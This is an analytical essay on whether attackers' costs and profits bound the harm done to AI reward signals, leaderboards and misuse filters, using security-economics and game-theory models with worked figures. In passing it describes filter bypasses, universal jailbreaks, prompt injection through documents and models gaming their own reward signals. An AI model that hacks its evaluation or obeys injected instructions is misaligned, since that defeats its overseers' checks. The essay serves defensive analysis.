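# Do attackers' costs and profits limit the damage they do to AI reward signals and safeguards?

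## AI proxies, outside attackers and the claim that attacks stop when they stop paying

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure. For example, schools use test scores to judge how well children are educated, and universities use citation counts to judge the quality of research. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that a proxy can leave out part of what matters, weight the parts crudely, or measure something else that is only correlated with the goal.

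AI developers rely on proxies because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless answer. To train a chatbot, for instance, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. A public leaderboard ranks models by the votes of website visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick one. A misuse filter is a program that scans a request, or a model's draft answer, and blocks whatever looks like help with a fraud or a weapon. The developer cares about what happens in the world afterwards but can check only the text.

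An AI system's reward signal consists of the scores, votes and feedback used to train or rank it. A safeguard is a measure that stops the system from helping with harmful requests, such as a filter, or refusal training, which teaches the model to decline. Outsiders can influence both. Anyone can vote on an open leaderboard, many chatbots collect ratings from their users, and every filter runs on text that the user wrote.

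### Goodhart's law and the chosen error

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The looser modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which this happens:

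- **Regressional:** whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
- **Extremal:** hard selection pushes the system into unusual states, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person relying on the proxy intervenes and breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises the marks and nobody has learned more.
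- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, causes the collapse.

An adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, by exploiting noise, steering towards extreme states or changing what causes what, so the adversarial variant is not really a fourth mechanism. It differs in that someone has chosen the error for a purpose. In a small model by Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator (their word for whoever relies on the proxy) has a goal G but sees only the metric M = G + X, where X is error. An agent who knows this adopts its own metric, the product of X and the agent's goal. Across all possible states, that product need not correlate with the agent's goal. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M, which tend to have a high X, and among those states the agent's metric and goal rise together. The regulator's selection therefore ends up serving the agent.

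Average error rates are a poor guide to what an adversary can do. If a filter misses one in a thousand harmful requests in ordinary traffic, an attacker who finds the kind of request it misses can send that kind every time.

The regulator may have created the motive for an attack. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. A leaderboard whose top places bring in customers offers the same kind of reward.

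Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that there is little room to avoid these problems by designing a better proxy. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable if improving its score can never make the true result worse. If the system can behave in any possible way, including partly at random, two reward functions can form an unhackable pair only if one of them is constant. A constant reward function rewards all behaviour equally, so it is useless as a guide. Unhackable pairs do exist for more restricted sets of behaviour. Still, a developer who cannot expect a proxy without exploitable errors has good reason to ask how much it costs to exploit them.

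### Outsiders and systems that game their own training

Asking whether costs and profits limit attacks makes sense only for some adversaries, because AI researchers also use "adversarial" for the system under training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how models drift from what people want as they train harder against a reward model. It uses "adversarial Goodhart" to mean that the trained model itself manipulates the proxy, which the models in its experiments were too weak to do.

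An external adversary is a person or organisation outside the developer, such as a vendor buying votes or a fraudster rewording a request until it passes the filter. Each attempt takes money, time or risk, and outsiders can decide to stop, whereas a model in training cannot. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove from a short list of assumptions that an agent optimised against an evaluation covering only some dimensions of quality will put too little effort into the rest. The result does not depend on an opponent who might stop if attacks became unprofitable. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that above some level of capability the agent would begin to degrade the evaluation itself. Making attacks more expensive, slower or riskier may deter outsiders, but it does not stop a model from gaming its own evaluation.

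### From blocking attacks to pricing them

The idea of defending a system by making attacks expensive comes from security economics, a field that took shape around 2001. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a talk he gave that December, Anderson argued that bad incentives were at least as much to blame for poor security as technical flaws. Until then, most people had thought security was a technical matter that better access controls, better firewalls and formal proofs would solve. His best-known evidence was that American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less. According to Anderson's *Security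 Economics*, the first workshop on the subject, held in June 2002, grew out of his visits to Berkeley to work with the economist Hal Varian.

Anderson also argued against trying to block everything, because a defender would have to find every bug to stop an attacker who needs only one. In his example, a large program contains a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds far more, but Anderson puts the chance that they include the attacker's bug at only 10%. His inputs give about 1%, which makes his argument stronger.

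Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, argued that ordinary security depends on value, locks and punishment. Burglars weigh what they would gain against the risk of punishment. Any competent burglar can open an ordinary lock, but locks keep out casual intruders by making break-ins harder, and police make a life of crime unattractive. A bank's safe deposit box gives near-perfect protection, but it is so expensive and inconvenient that people use it for very few things. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World Slides* describes the aim as making sure that "break-ins aren't a paying business". He made an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no court can punish the attacker.

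*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to prevent breaches. The firm faces an expected loss and can spend money to lower the probability of a breach, but each further dollar lowers it by less. For two broad families of curves relating spending to breach probability, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one numerical example, attacks always succeed if the firm spends nothing, and its expected loss is $400,000. The firm should then spend $100,000, even though half of attacks would still succeed by the paper's formula, so a sensible firm in this model tolerates many breaches.

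That 37% is a limit on what the defender should spend. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, so attackers in their model do not react to the defences. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate a limit on what attackers will do. Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses, which some AI safeguards exist partly to prevent.

A year later, Schechter and Smith (2003) considered the attacker's side in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*. They proposed that a system is secure enough when breaking into it costs a thief more than the theft brings in. They also warned that a thief who finds a flaw in widely used software can rob every organisation that runs it, so each organisation must compare what the flaw costs the thief with the loot from all the victims, not just the value of its own data. The same applies to a popular AI model, since one way past its filter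 may work for many users.

### The claim under test

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models precisely when gaming a proxy is worthwhile. For example, if a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and selects on that, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, the school publishes a rule that scores each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject), and each applicant may then alter their data at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, so an applicant cheats only if the cheapest successful change costs less than 2. The cost need not be money. Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on spam from a Brazilian review site, where a spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link to malware, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. Someone who disguises a harmful request to an AI system may face a similar loss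 if the disguise makes the answer less useful.

Goodhart himself, with Hennessy, modelled a version of this problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), in which a statistician publishes a prediction formula and people manipulate their data to score well. If the cost of manipulation rises with its square, the resulting prediction error is inversely proportional to the cost parameter, so doubling the parameter halves the error. A statistician who knows the costs can also subtract the manipulation in advance. Research in this area, including *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) despite its title, still starts from the assumption that manipulators are rational.

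In its strongest form, the claim is that outsiders manipulate a reward signal or a safeguard only when they expect to gain more than they spend. On this view, a developer can stop attacks by making a proxy cost more to fool, including failed attempts, than success is worth to the people who might try. Even where the defences fall short of this, attackers as a group would not keep spending more than they take, so the amount they could gain would limit their effort and therefore the damage.

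The last step is the doubtful one, and explaining why requires three quantities. Attack cost is everything the attacker must spend, including on finding targets, on failed attempts and on turning access into gain. Attacker gain is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. Defender loss is what the defender and third parties lose from it.

The claim is strongest in cases like the following, which uses invented figures. A vendor of AI models wants a higher place on a leaderboard. It would spend $2,000 on fake accounts, including those the site catches and deletes, and earn $5,000 in extra profit from the better ranking, for a net gain of $3,000. The site and the customers who choose the wrong model would together lose $60,000. If the site adds checks that raise the cost of the attack to $6,000, the vendor gives up. Raising the attack's cost by $4,000 therefore prevents $60,000 of harm,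 an attractive bargain for the defender.

But if the harm had been $6 million, the vendor would still have spent $2,000 to earn $5,000, because the defender's loss does not affect the vendor's profit. The vendor's potential earnings limit how much it will spend, but they do not limit the harm unless its gain is somehow linked to the defender's loss.

One would expect the claim to fail in three places, most obviously where automation is cheap. If software does for $600 what used to cost $6,000, the vendor can profit again and the site's checks have only delayed the attacks. In 2003, Schechter and Smith described three limits on thieves who automate: a program could not tailor the theft to each victim, it relied on fixed assumptions about the defences, and a flood of break-ins attracted notice. An AI agent that adapts to each target would weaken at least the first two.

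Some attackers, such as ideological ones, are not after money. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, but they explicitly exclude terrorists from that assumption. Lampson attributes much of the computer vandalism of his day to entertainment and the pursuit of status. The imaginary attacker in Anderson's bug-hunting argument works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers. A high attack cost may exhaust such an attacker's budget or push them toward an easier target, but it cannot deter them by making the attack unprofitable, because they were not seeking a profit.

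Even if attackers are as greedy and rational as the theory requires, their payoff may have nothing to do with the defender's loss. A thief may sell something for a few hundred dollars that costs the victim a fortune to put right. Schechter and Smith observe that competitors and terrorists benefit from the damage itself, so a larger loss gives them a stronger reason to attack.

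## Economic models of when an attack is worth making

Suppose an attack costs C per attempt, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it succeeds. Its average profit is pG − C, so an attacker who cares only about money should go ahead only if pG exceeds C. For example, an attack that costs $300 and works one time in ten has to bring in more than $3,000 when it works, because each success must cover the cost of ten attempts on average.

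Most attackers can also decide how much to spend. Spending more raises the chance of success, but each extra dollar usually raises it by less, so a rational attacker stops when one more dollar would add only a dollar of expected gain. Because the attacker could have spent nothing, the chosen plan cannot lose money on average. Total spending therefore never exceeds the expected gain, pG, and since p is at most 1, it never exceeds G either.

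Security researchers have built several models on this cap. The models differ mainly in what they count as cost and in whether the attacker can see the defences before deciding whether to attack.

### Flaws that work more than once

Schechter and Smith put a price on a flaw in widely used software by imagining a thief who uses it to rob one victim after another. Each theft brings in some expected loot, less the chance of conviction times the dollar equivalent of the punishment. Each theft also carries some chance that defenders work out how the thief got in, after which everyone patches the flaw and the spree ends. Adding up all the future thefts gives

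value of the flaw = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) ÷ chance of exposure per theft

Suppose each victim holds $1,000, 80% of attempted thefts succeed, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $20,000 (all figures are invented). Each attempt is then worth $600 on average, which is $800 in expected loot minus $200 in expected punishment. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw it exploits, a thief would pay up to $12,000 for the flaw, twelve times what any single victim can lose. Doubling the chance of exposure to 10% halves the flaw's value to $6,000, even if defenders block no more thefts and the police catch no more thieves. Halving the success rate instead would cut the value to $4,000, because the expected loot falls while the expected punishment stays the same.

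Other thieves automate and hit many victims at once, before anyone can issue a patch. Exposure no longer limits them, but each extra target raises the chance of losing the whole haul. If every target holds the same loot and adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief in Schechter and Smith's model stops at about 50 targets, with an even chance of ending with nothing. But if all the targets use the same packaged defence, each one after the first adds very little risk, and the thief has little reason to stop. Similarly, someone who has got past a popular AI model's safeguards once runs little extra risk by doing it again, unless the developer notices.

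### Profit across a crowd

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why attackers don't exploit weak security more often. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer have their accounts emptied. If security were only as good as its weakest point, thieves would rob people with such passwords every day.

One proposed explanation is that an internet criminal usually picks a method and tries it on many people, rather than picking one victim and looking for her weakest point. The method has to be profitable across everyone he targets, including those on whom it fails. His expected gain from each person is the chance that the person falls for the attack multiplied by what he would gain if they did. His expected profit is the sum of these gains, reduced to allow for the chance that a bank stops the fraud, minus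 the cost of the campaign.

In their example, a customer protects $100 with her dog's name. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as a password, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. A thief then gets into one account for every million people he tries. Other thieves using the same method get into the same account, so if 100 of them try it, each can expect to make $1 per million people. Looking up a million dogs' names costs far more than that. The customer is safe because too few other people have chosen passwords like hers for the attack to pay.

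Two things that protect a person with weak security do not carry over neatly to AI safeguards. The first is that only one thief can take a given $100, whereas two people can use the same trick on a chatbot and both get the full answer. The second is that a thief has to guess whose security is weak. An attacker does not have to do this with a chatbot, because every user faces the same filter.

For an attacker who wants money, the average gain across all attempts, including failed ones, must exceed the average cost. Herley (2014) stated this general condition, the profit constraint, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*.

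How much costs limit attackers depends on how those costs grow with the number of targets. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes between scalable and non-scalable attacks. Scalable attacks, such as phishing emails and computer worms, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Non-scalable attacks take effort for every target, such as researching where a victim went to school in order to answer a security question. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, but they are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. Targeted attackers reach fewer people, so they have to find victims who are worth much more than average, which is possible only if that value is visible from outside. By this definition, a prompt that gets any user past a model's safeguards is scalable, while one that somebody has to rework by hand for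 each request is not.

Herley concedes that the constraint disappears if an attack costs nothing or the prize is infinite. Any chance of success would then make an attack worthwhile, and the defender would again have to block everything. He thinks neither happens, and concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort". No prize is infinite, and if attacks were free, every target would be under constant attack and there would be far more spam than there is. Scripts need infrastructure, and one that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. Above all, getting into an account is much easier than getting money out of it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a password thief needs "money mules", who accept a transfer and send the money on by a route the bank cannot reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers.

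These arguments show that attacks cost something, but a defender who hopes to stop attacks by making them unprofitable needs them to cost more than attackers expect to gain. A cost of one cent satisfies Herley's premise but would deter almost nobody from seeking a $10 prize. Cost can also fall a long way relative to expected gain without reaching zero. Vauda notes in *Failure got cheap* that a toy model by Carlini and colleagues (2025) implies that cheap exploits make even niche software worth attacking. The difficulty of cashing out protects only against attackers who want money. Herley accepts that for attackers with other aims, gaining access is often all they need to do. For example, someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot has them as soon as it answers.

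### Looking for one target in 10,000

An attacker who must spend effort on each target needs to know whom to attack, and Herley analyses this as if it were a medical test. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a viable target, meaning that the attack would work on them and pay, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to stay in business. Choosing at random will not do. The attacker needs some visible sign, such as an occupation or a postcode, that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else. The 500 is the success rate the attacker needs, 1 in 20, divided by the rate in the population, 1 in 10,000. (This is an approximation for rare targets; the exact answer is about 526.)

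In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable targets. If half of them show the sign, and only one in a thousand of everyone else does, the attacker approaches about 1,050 people and succeeds with 50, which is close to the required rate. The attacker never contacts the other 50 viable targets.

Few tests are that good. By Herley's figures, mammograms flag women who have cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who do not, even after decades of work and millions of examples. As viable targets get rarer, an attacker must be more selective and so misses a larger share of them. If one person in 100,000 is viable and one in ten attempts must succeed, an attacker using the classifier in Herley's illustration could profitably attack fewer than 1% of viable targets. He suggests that defenders make viable targets even harder to find by planting decoys, such as fake bank accounts that waste an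 attacker's time.

How far this protects an AI system depends on who the victim is. A criminal who wants to trick companies' AI assistants into paying false invoices has to find companies where the trick works and the money can be collected, which is the problem Herley describes. A vendor who wants to rig a leaderboard has almost no searching to do, because there are few leaderboards and they are well known. The same is true of someone trying to get past a popular chatbot's filter. Herley's argument depends largely on the difficulty of finding suitable victims, so it applies much less to these two attacks.

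### A defender who moves first

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models a defender who chooses how much to spend, knowing that an attacker will see the result and respond. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Ebel and Mitra adapted theirs from a Cold War model of weapons deployment developed at the RAND Corporation around 1951.

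At the start, each attempt on the system succeeds with probability v. The defender spends money to bring that probability down to s. The attacker then chooses a number of attempts, y, at a cost of c each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y, and success is worth G, so the attacker picks the y that maximises

G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

A second success adds nothing, so each further attempt is worth less than the one before. If s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is low enough, even the first attempt is not worth making. The cut-off is 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from success. This is close to c/G when c is small compared with G. Ebel and Mitra use "price of deterrence" for the amount the defender must spend to lower s to the cut-off.

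In the main illustration, the attacker's prize and the defender's loss are both 10, an attempt costs 1, and attempts on the undefended system succeed 75% of the time. Spending z on defence reduces the success rate to 0.75/(1 + z). The attacker gives up once the rate falls to about 9.5%, which costs the defender 6.88. That is a lot compared with a loss of 10, but it is less than the expected loss of about 9.3 with no defence.

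Before defences reach that point, improving them at first makes the attacker try harder. By the model's formulas, the attacker makes the equivalent of 1.9 attempts against the undefended system and 3.7 once the defender has spent 2.15. Effort then declines, reaching zero when spending reaches 6.88. The chance of a breach falls throughout, from 93% with no defence to 63% at 2.15 and zero at 6.88. A defender who judged by the number of attempts would therefore think that spending the first 2.15 had made matters worse.

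The attacker spends at most 1/e of the prize, or about 37%. This limit is tighter than the basic condition, and it applies to the attacker, whereas Gordon and Loeb's 37% applies to the defender. It assumes that attempts are independent and all cost the same, but Ebel and Mitra acknowledge that real attackers may also face large fixed costs.

Even a defender who can afford deterrence may be better off without it. In another of their examples, the attacker's prize and the defender's loss are both $100,000, and each attempt costs $10,000. If attempts on the undefended system succeed 79% of the time, the defender's best choice under the formulas is to spend about $90,000 on deterrence. At 81%, the best choice is to spend nothing, because deterrence would cost about $102,000, more than the expected loss of about $94,000 without it. Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends partly on the ratio of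 the defender's loss to the attacker's gain, each divided by that side's cost per unit of effort. The higher this ratio, the weaker a system can be at the start and still be worth the cost of deterrence.

### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply this kind of game to AI systems. One of their examples is an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for its owner. An attacker can redirect it by hiding instructions in a document. In their model, such a system has a flaw that neither the attacker nor the defender has found yet, and both race to find it.

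The attacker pays in advance for an amount of search effort, a, at a price of c_A per unit. Each unit adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the flaw, so the search takes 1/(ra) days on average. The defender's testing finds and fixes the flaw at rate m, or in 1/m days on average. Each side's chance of success stays constant over time, so the attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m).

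If the defender comes first, the opportunity is gone and nobody suffers harm. If the attacker does, the flaw stays usable until the defender repairs it. Repairs happen at rate μ, so this takes 1/μ days on average, and the attacker earns v for each day. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a

This is pG − C again, with v/μ as the gain, the fraction as the probability and c_A × a as the cost.

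In an invented example, an attacker would earn $1,000 a day from a working exploit, with r = 0.1 and c_A = $100. The defender's testing takes four days on average to find a flaw (a rate of 0.25 a day), and repairs take one day on average (μ = 1). Winning the race is then worth $1,000 to the attacker. Majumdar and Chavan's own numbers are also illustrative.

| Units of effort | Cost | Chance of winning | Expected gain | Net |
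|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 29% | $286 | $186 |
| 2.5 | $250 | 50% | $500 | $250 |
| 5 | $500 | 67% | $667 | $167 |
| 7.5 | $750 | 75% | $750 | $0 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 80% | $800 | −$200 |

The attacker does best by buying 2.5 units for $250, which gives a 50% chance of winning and an average profit of $250. The attacker would at least break even on average with any purchase up to 7.5 units, but each extra unit past 2.5 costs more than it brings in.

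To find the best amount in general, note that a little more effort raises the expected gain at the rate (v/μ) × rm/(ra + m)². Setting that equal to c_A and solving for a gives

a = (1/r) × [√(vrm / (c_A × μ)) − m]

or zero if the bracket is negative. In the example, the square root is 0.5, the bracket is 0.25 and a is 2.5.

The bracket falls to zero, and the attacker stays away, once

m × μ ≥ vr / c_A

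This is the deterrence threshold. (The theorem in the paper has ">", but its proof gives "≥".) In the example, the right-hand side is 1 and the left-hand side is 0.25, so the defender has to quadruple the product. Finding flaws in one day instead of four would be enough, as would repairing them in six hours instead of a day, or doubling both rates. Raising the product to 0.5 helps, but attacks continue and the attacker still wins 29% of races.

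The $250 is the most this attacker would ever spend while repairs take a day, because under the formula spending on the search never exceeds a quarter of v/μ, however good or bad the defender's testing is. If testing were much worse, with m at 0.01, the attacker would spend only $90 and win 90% of the time. A small attack budget can therefore be a sign of weak defences.

Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. If the price of effort fell from $100 to $10 a unit, with m back at 0.25, the attacker would buy 13.3 units for $133, win 84% of races and net about $709. It would spend about half as much as before and win far more often. The deterrence threshold would rise from 1 to 10, so a defender who still took a day to make repairs would have to find flaws in under two and a half hours to deter the attack.

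### Whether deterrence is worth buying

How much protection is worth paying for depends on the defender's loss, which Majumdar and Chavan write as L for each day that the attacker can use the flaw. They first hold the speed of repair fixed and let the defender buy faster discovery at a price of κ for each unit added to m. Each further unit reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. The defender should go all the way to the threshold only if the last bit of testing still saves as much as it costs, which means

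κ ≤ L × c_A / (2vr)

If testing costs more than this, the defender should buy too little to make attacks unprofitable, or no extra testing at all, and accept some attacks. The same can happen when the defender can also buy faster repair. In one numerical case, the best policy is to invest in both testing and faster repair, and the attacker still gets in a third of the time.

If the attack cost c_A halves, the threshold doubles and the highest price worth paying for testing halves. Cheaper attacks therefore make deterrence both harder to reach and harder to justify. If a defender can improve both testing and repair, however, the cost of deterrence grows more slowly than the threshold, roughly with its square root once the threshold is far above existing defences. A hundredfold fall in attack cost would then raise the cost of deterrence about tenfold.

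Majumdar and Chavan varied the attack cost in their numerical examples and found that below a certain level, the defender should stop trying to deter attacks and focus on shortening them. At the lowest cost they tried, the defender bought faster repair and no extra testing. The expected time under compromise was then 0.30 time units, compared with 0.79 when the defender could buy only testing.

### Known payoffs, one attacker and one flaw

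Both games assume the attacker can see the defences and knows what success would bring. Suppose the defender in the worked example reaches the threshold exactly, with m and μ both at 1 a day, but the attacker wrongly believes the exploit would earn $4,000 a day. The attacker buys 10 units of effort for $1,000, wins half the races and loses $500 on average. Such attackers may learn or run out of money, but until they do, the defender suffers breaches from unprofitable attacks. Strong defences that outsiders don't know about also fail to deter attackers, though they stop some attacks. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side might spread false estimates of the gain or the loss to push the other into a bad decision.

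The attackers in both games are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average outcome. The attacker who spends $250 in the worked example has an even chance of losing it all or coming out about $750 ahead. Someone down to their last $250 might refuse. A keen gambler might accept much worse odds, and the deterrence threshold would then be too low to stop them. The gain in these models is money, and Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame.

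Each game has only one attacker. If ten people each put in the 2.5 units of effort that are best for a lone attacker, the chance that at least one of them would find the flaw before the defender would rise from 50% to 91%. Attackers competing for a single prize would each expect to gain less and so put in less effort, but people who can all use the same trick on a chatbot have no reason to cut back. The threshold still holds for any number of identical attackers, because it makes even the first unit of effort unprofitable for each of them. Real attackers differ, though, so the defender has to set the level high enough to deter whoever has the most to gain or the lowest search costs.

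The assumption of a single flaw may be the hardest to defend for AI systems. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, an attacker who loses the race stops, but a real attacker can look for another flaw. They also prove that repeated testing eventually closes every flaw in a finite set, provided that testers always have some minimum chance of finding each one and that repairs work and last. But the set may keep growing, for example as models accept longer inputs. Testing can then eventually close each flaw and still leave others open at any given time.

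A flaw can also be worth far more when an attacker can reuse it. A universal bypass is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, so its v must include its value for all of them, just as Schechter and Smith's thief counts the loot from every victim. If a universal bypass is worth 100 times as much as a trick that works for one request, the deterrence threshold is 100 times higher.

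## From what the attacker spends to what the defender loses

In the worked example, the attacker spends $250 looking for a flaw and finds one before the defender does half the time. When that happens, the attacker earns $1,000 a day until the defender repairs the flaw, which takes a day on average. None of these figures depends on what the defender loses. If each day of compromise costs the defender $1,000, the expected loss is half of that, or $500. If each day costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50,000, though the attacker still spends $250.

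The loss-to-gain ratio is the defender's loss from a successful attack divided by the attacker's gain. In Majumdar and Chavan's notation it is L/v, which is 1 if a day costs the defender $1,000 and 100 if it costs $100,000. It links the two sides' results:

expected loss = loss-to-gain ratio × attacker's expected gain

The loss can rise while the attacker's spending falls, as it does when the price of search effort drops from $100 to $10 a unit:

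| Price of effort | Attacker spends | Chance of success | Attacker's expected gain | Expected loss at $1,000 a day | Expected loss at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $250 | 50% | $500 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $10 | $133 | 84% | $842 | $842 | $84,200 |

An attacker's spending gives a minimum for the expected loss, not a maximum. A rational attacker spends no more than the expected gain, so the expected loss must be at least the ratio times the spending. If a profit-seeking attacker spent $250 and the ratio was 100, the expected loss was at least $25,000. To find a maximum, investigators would have to start from the gain. Success is worth $1,000 on average here, so even an attacker who was certain to succeed would cause an expected loss of no more than $100,000.

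That maximum covers one attacker who exploits one flaw once. For profit-seeking attackers as a group, the limit is

total expected loss ≤ highest ratio × highest gain per use × number of attackers × uses per attacker

If the defender loses $100 for every $1 the attacker gains, and the attacker gains $1,000 per use, ten uses could cost the defender $1 million and 10,000 uses could cost $1 billion. The attacker's budget is not part of this calculation. To bound the total loss, the defender needs limits on the ratio of loss to gain, the gain per use, and the number of uses.

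Many models avoid the problem by setting the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss. Ebel and Mitra's formulas treat the two amounts separately, but their main example sets both to 10. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) assume for simplicity that a successful attack transfers an object's whole value, V, from defender to attacker. They say that real losses are often larger. For example, a $1 million theft may damage a company's reputation and cost it far more in market value and future sales.

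The assumption also affects their conclusions about defenders. In their model, a defender gives up when so many attacks succeed that the defences cost more than they save. If the object is worth $10,000 and defending it costs $5,000, the defender gives up once more than half of attacks succeed. But if a successful attack really costs the defender $100,000, the cut-off rises to 95%. Guo and colleagues worry that AI will push defenders into giving up. By setting the ratio at 1, their model understates the harm from attacks and overstates how readily defenders would abandon their defences.

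### How attackers profit from damage

A limit on the attacker's gain limits the defender's loss only if the two are connected. A thief who empties a bank account, for example, gains roughly what the victim loses. A loss-indifferent attacker, such as the vendor who rigs a leaderboard, earns the same however much others lose. A loss-seeking attacker's goal is the defender's loss. *PREStO* (2019), a framework for analysing blockchains, suggests modelling such attackers by giving them the reverse of everyone else's payoff. Its example is a "Goldfinger attack", in which somebody damages one cryptocurrency to raise the value of others.

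The table below applies the worked example to all three, with effort again costing $100 a unit. The loss-seeking attacker would pay 10 cents to inflict a dollar of loss.

| Attacker's payoff | Spending if a day costs the defender $1,000 | Expected loss | Spending if a day costs the defender $100,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the defender loses | $250 | $500 | $4,750 | $95,000 |
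| $1,000 a day in every case | $250 | $500 | $250 | $50,000 |
| 10 cents per dollar of loss | $0 | $0 | $1,331 | $84,200 |

A limit on what a thief gains also limits what the defender loses. The thief's spending is still a poor guide to that loss, since spending $4,750 brings in an expected $95,000. Many people who game a metric also have a reason to limit the damage, because a top place on a leaderboard that nobody trusts attracts no customers.

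The loss-indifferent attacker behaves the same way in both situations, so no one can tell from the attack whether it will cost the defender $500 or $50,000. The loss-seeking attacker attacks only the more valuable system. This attacker earns no revenue to fund the next attempt, so they can spend only what they are prepared to lose.

Defences that work by raising costs usually target attackers who want money. In *Security Without Detection*, Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025) propose protecting small internet-connected devices by making visitors solve puzzles, wait, and sort real data from decoys. Their model has separate terms for the attacker's benefit and the defender's loss, and the attacker gives up when the cost of attacking exceeds the benefit. Using their inputs, 10,000 attempts would cost an attacker about $1,445 (the paper prints $147) and the defender half a cent. Although the attacker's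 cost is far higher than the defender's, an attacker who expected to gain $2,000 would still pay it. Singh and colleagues exclude states with unlimited budgets from their claims.

### What a saboteur's budget can buy

Blockchain designers have had to plan from early on for attackers who want to make others lose money. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner. In one common design, validators lock up deposits and earn rewards for signing messages that confirm new entries. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) measures sabotage by its griefing factor, which is N if an attacker can make the other participants lose $N by giving up $1. The factor is infinite if harming others costs the attacker nothing or makes the attacker money.

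Suppose 100 validators share $1,000, earning $10 each, and an attacker controls 50 of them, which Buterin treats as enough to ignore other validators' messages. If the attacker ignores ten validators, they lose $10 each and the attacker loses nothing, so the griefing factor is infinite. Buterin would fix this by cutting everyone's reward when signatures are missing. With 90 signatures out of 100, each signer receives $9 instead of $10. The attacker's 50 validators lose $50 in total, the ten victims lose $100 and the 40 bystanders lose $40, so the factor is 140/50, or 2.8. It approaches 3 if the attacker ignores very few validators and falls to 2 if it ignores all 50 of the others.

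A finite factor gives a bound that does not depend on profit:

loss to others ≤ attacker's budget × griefing factor

Under Buterin's rule, someone willing to lose $1,000 could make the others lose at most $3,000. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* points out that a designer can calculate the griefing factor without knowing why anyone would attack. The designer still needs some upper limit on what an attacker would sacrifice, and that limit depends on rewards from outside the system. The paper also predicts that some "trolls" will accept small losses for social or ideological reasons.

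The bound also applies to the worked example if the attacker earns nothing and wants only to hurt the defender. When compromise costs $100,000 a day and effort costs $100 a unit, the first dollar spent on search adds $400 to the expected loss, and each later dollar adds a little less. A saboteur with $25 can therefore cause an expected loss of at most $10,000 (the exact figure is about $9,100). If effort costs only $10 a unit, the first dollar adds $4,000, and the same $25 causes an expected loss of $50,000.

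A valid bound must use the highest factor that any attacker can achieve. In *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol*, Buterin, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2019) studied validators who refuse to vote and put the factor between 1/3 and 1. But the formulas in their table give a much higher factor when one missing vote takes support below the required two-thirds, because every validator then loses a shared bonus. A validator with 1% of the deposits could then cost the others about 25 times what it gave up.

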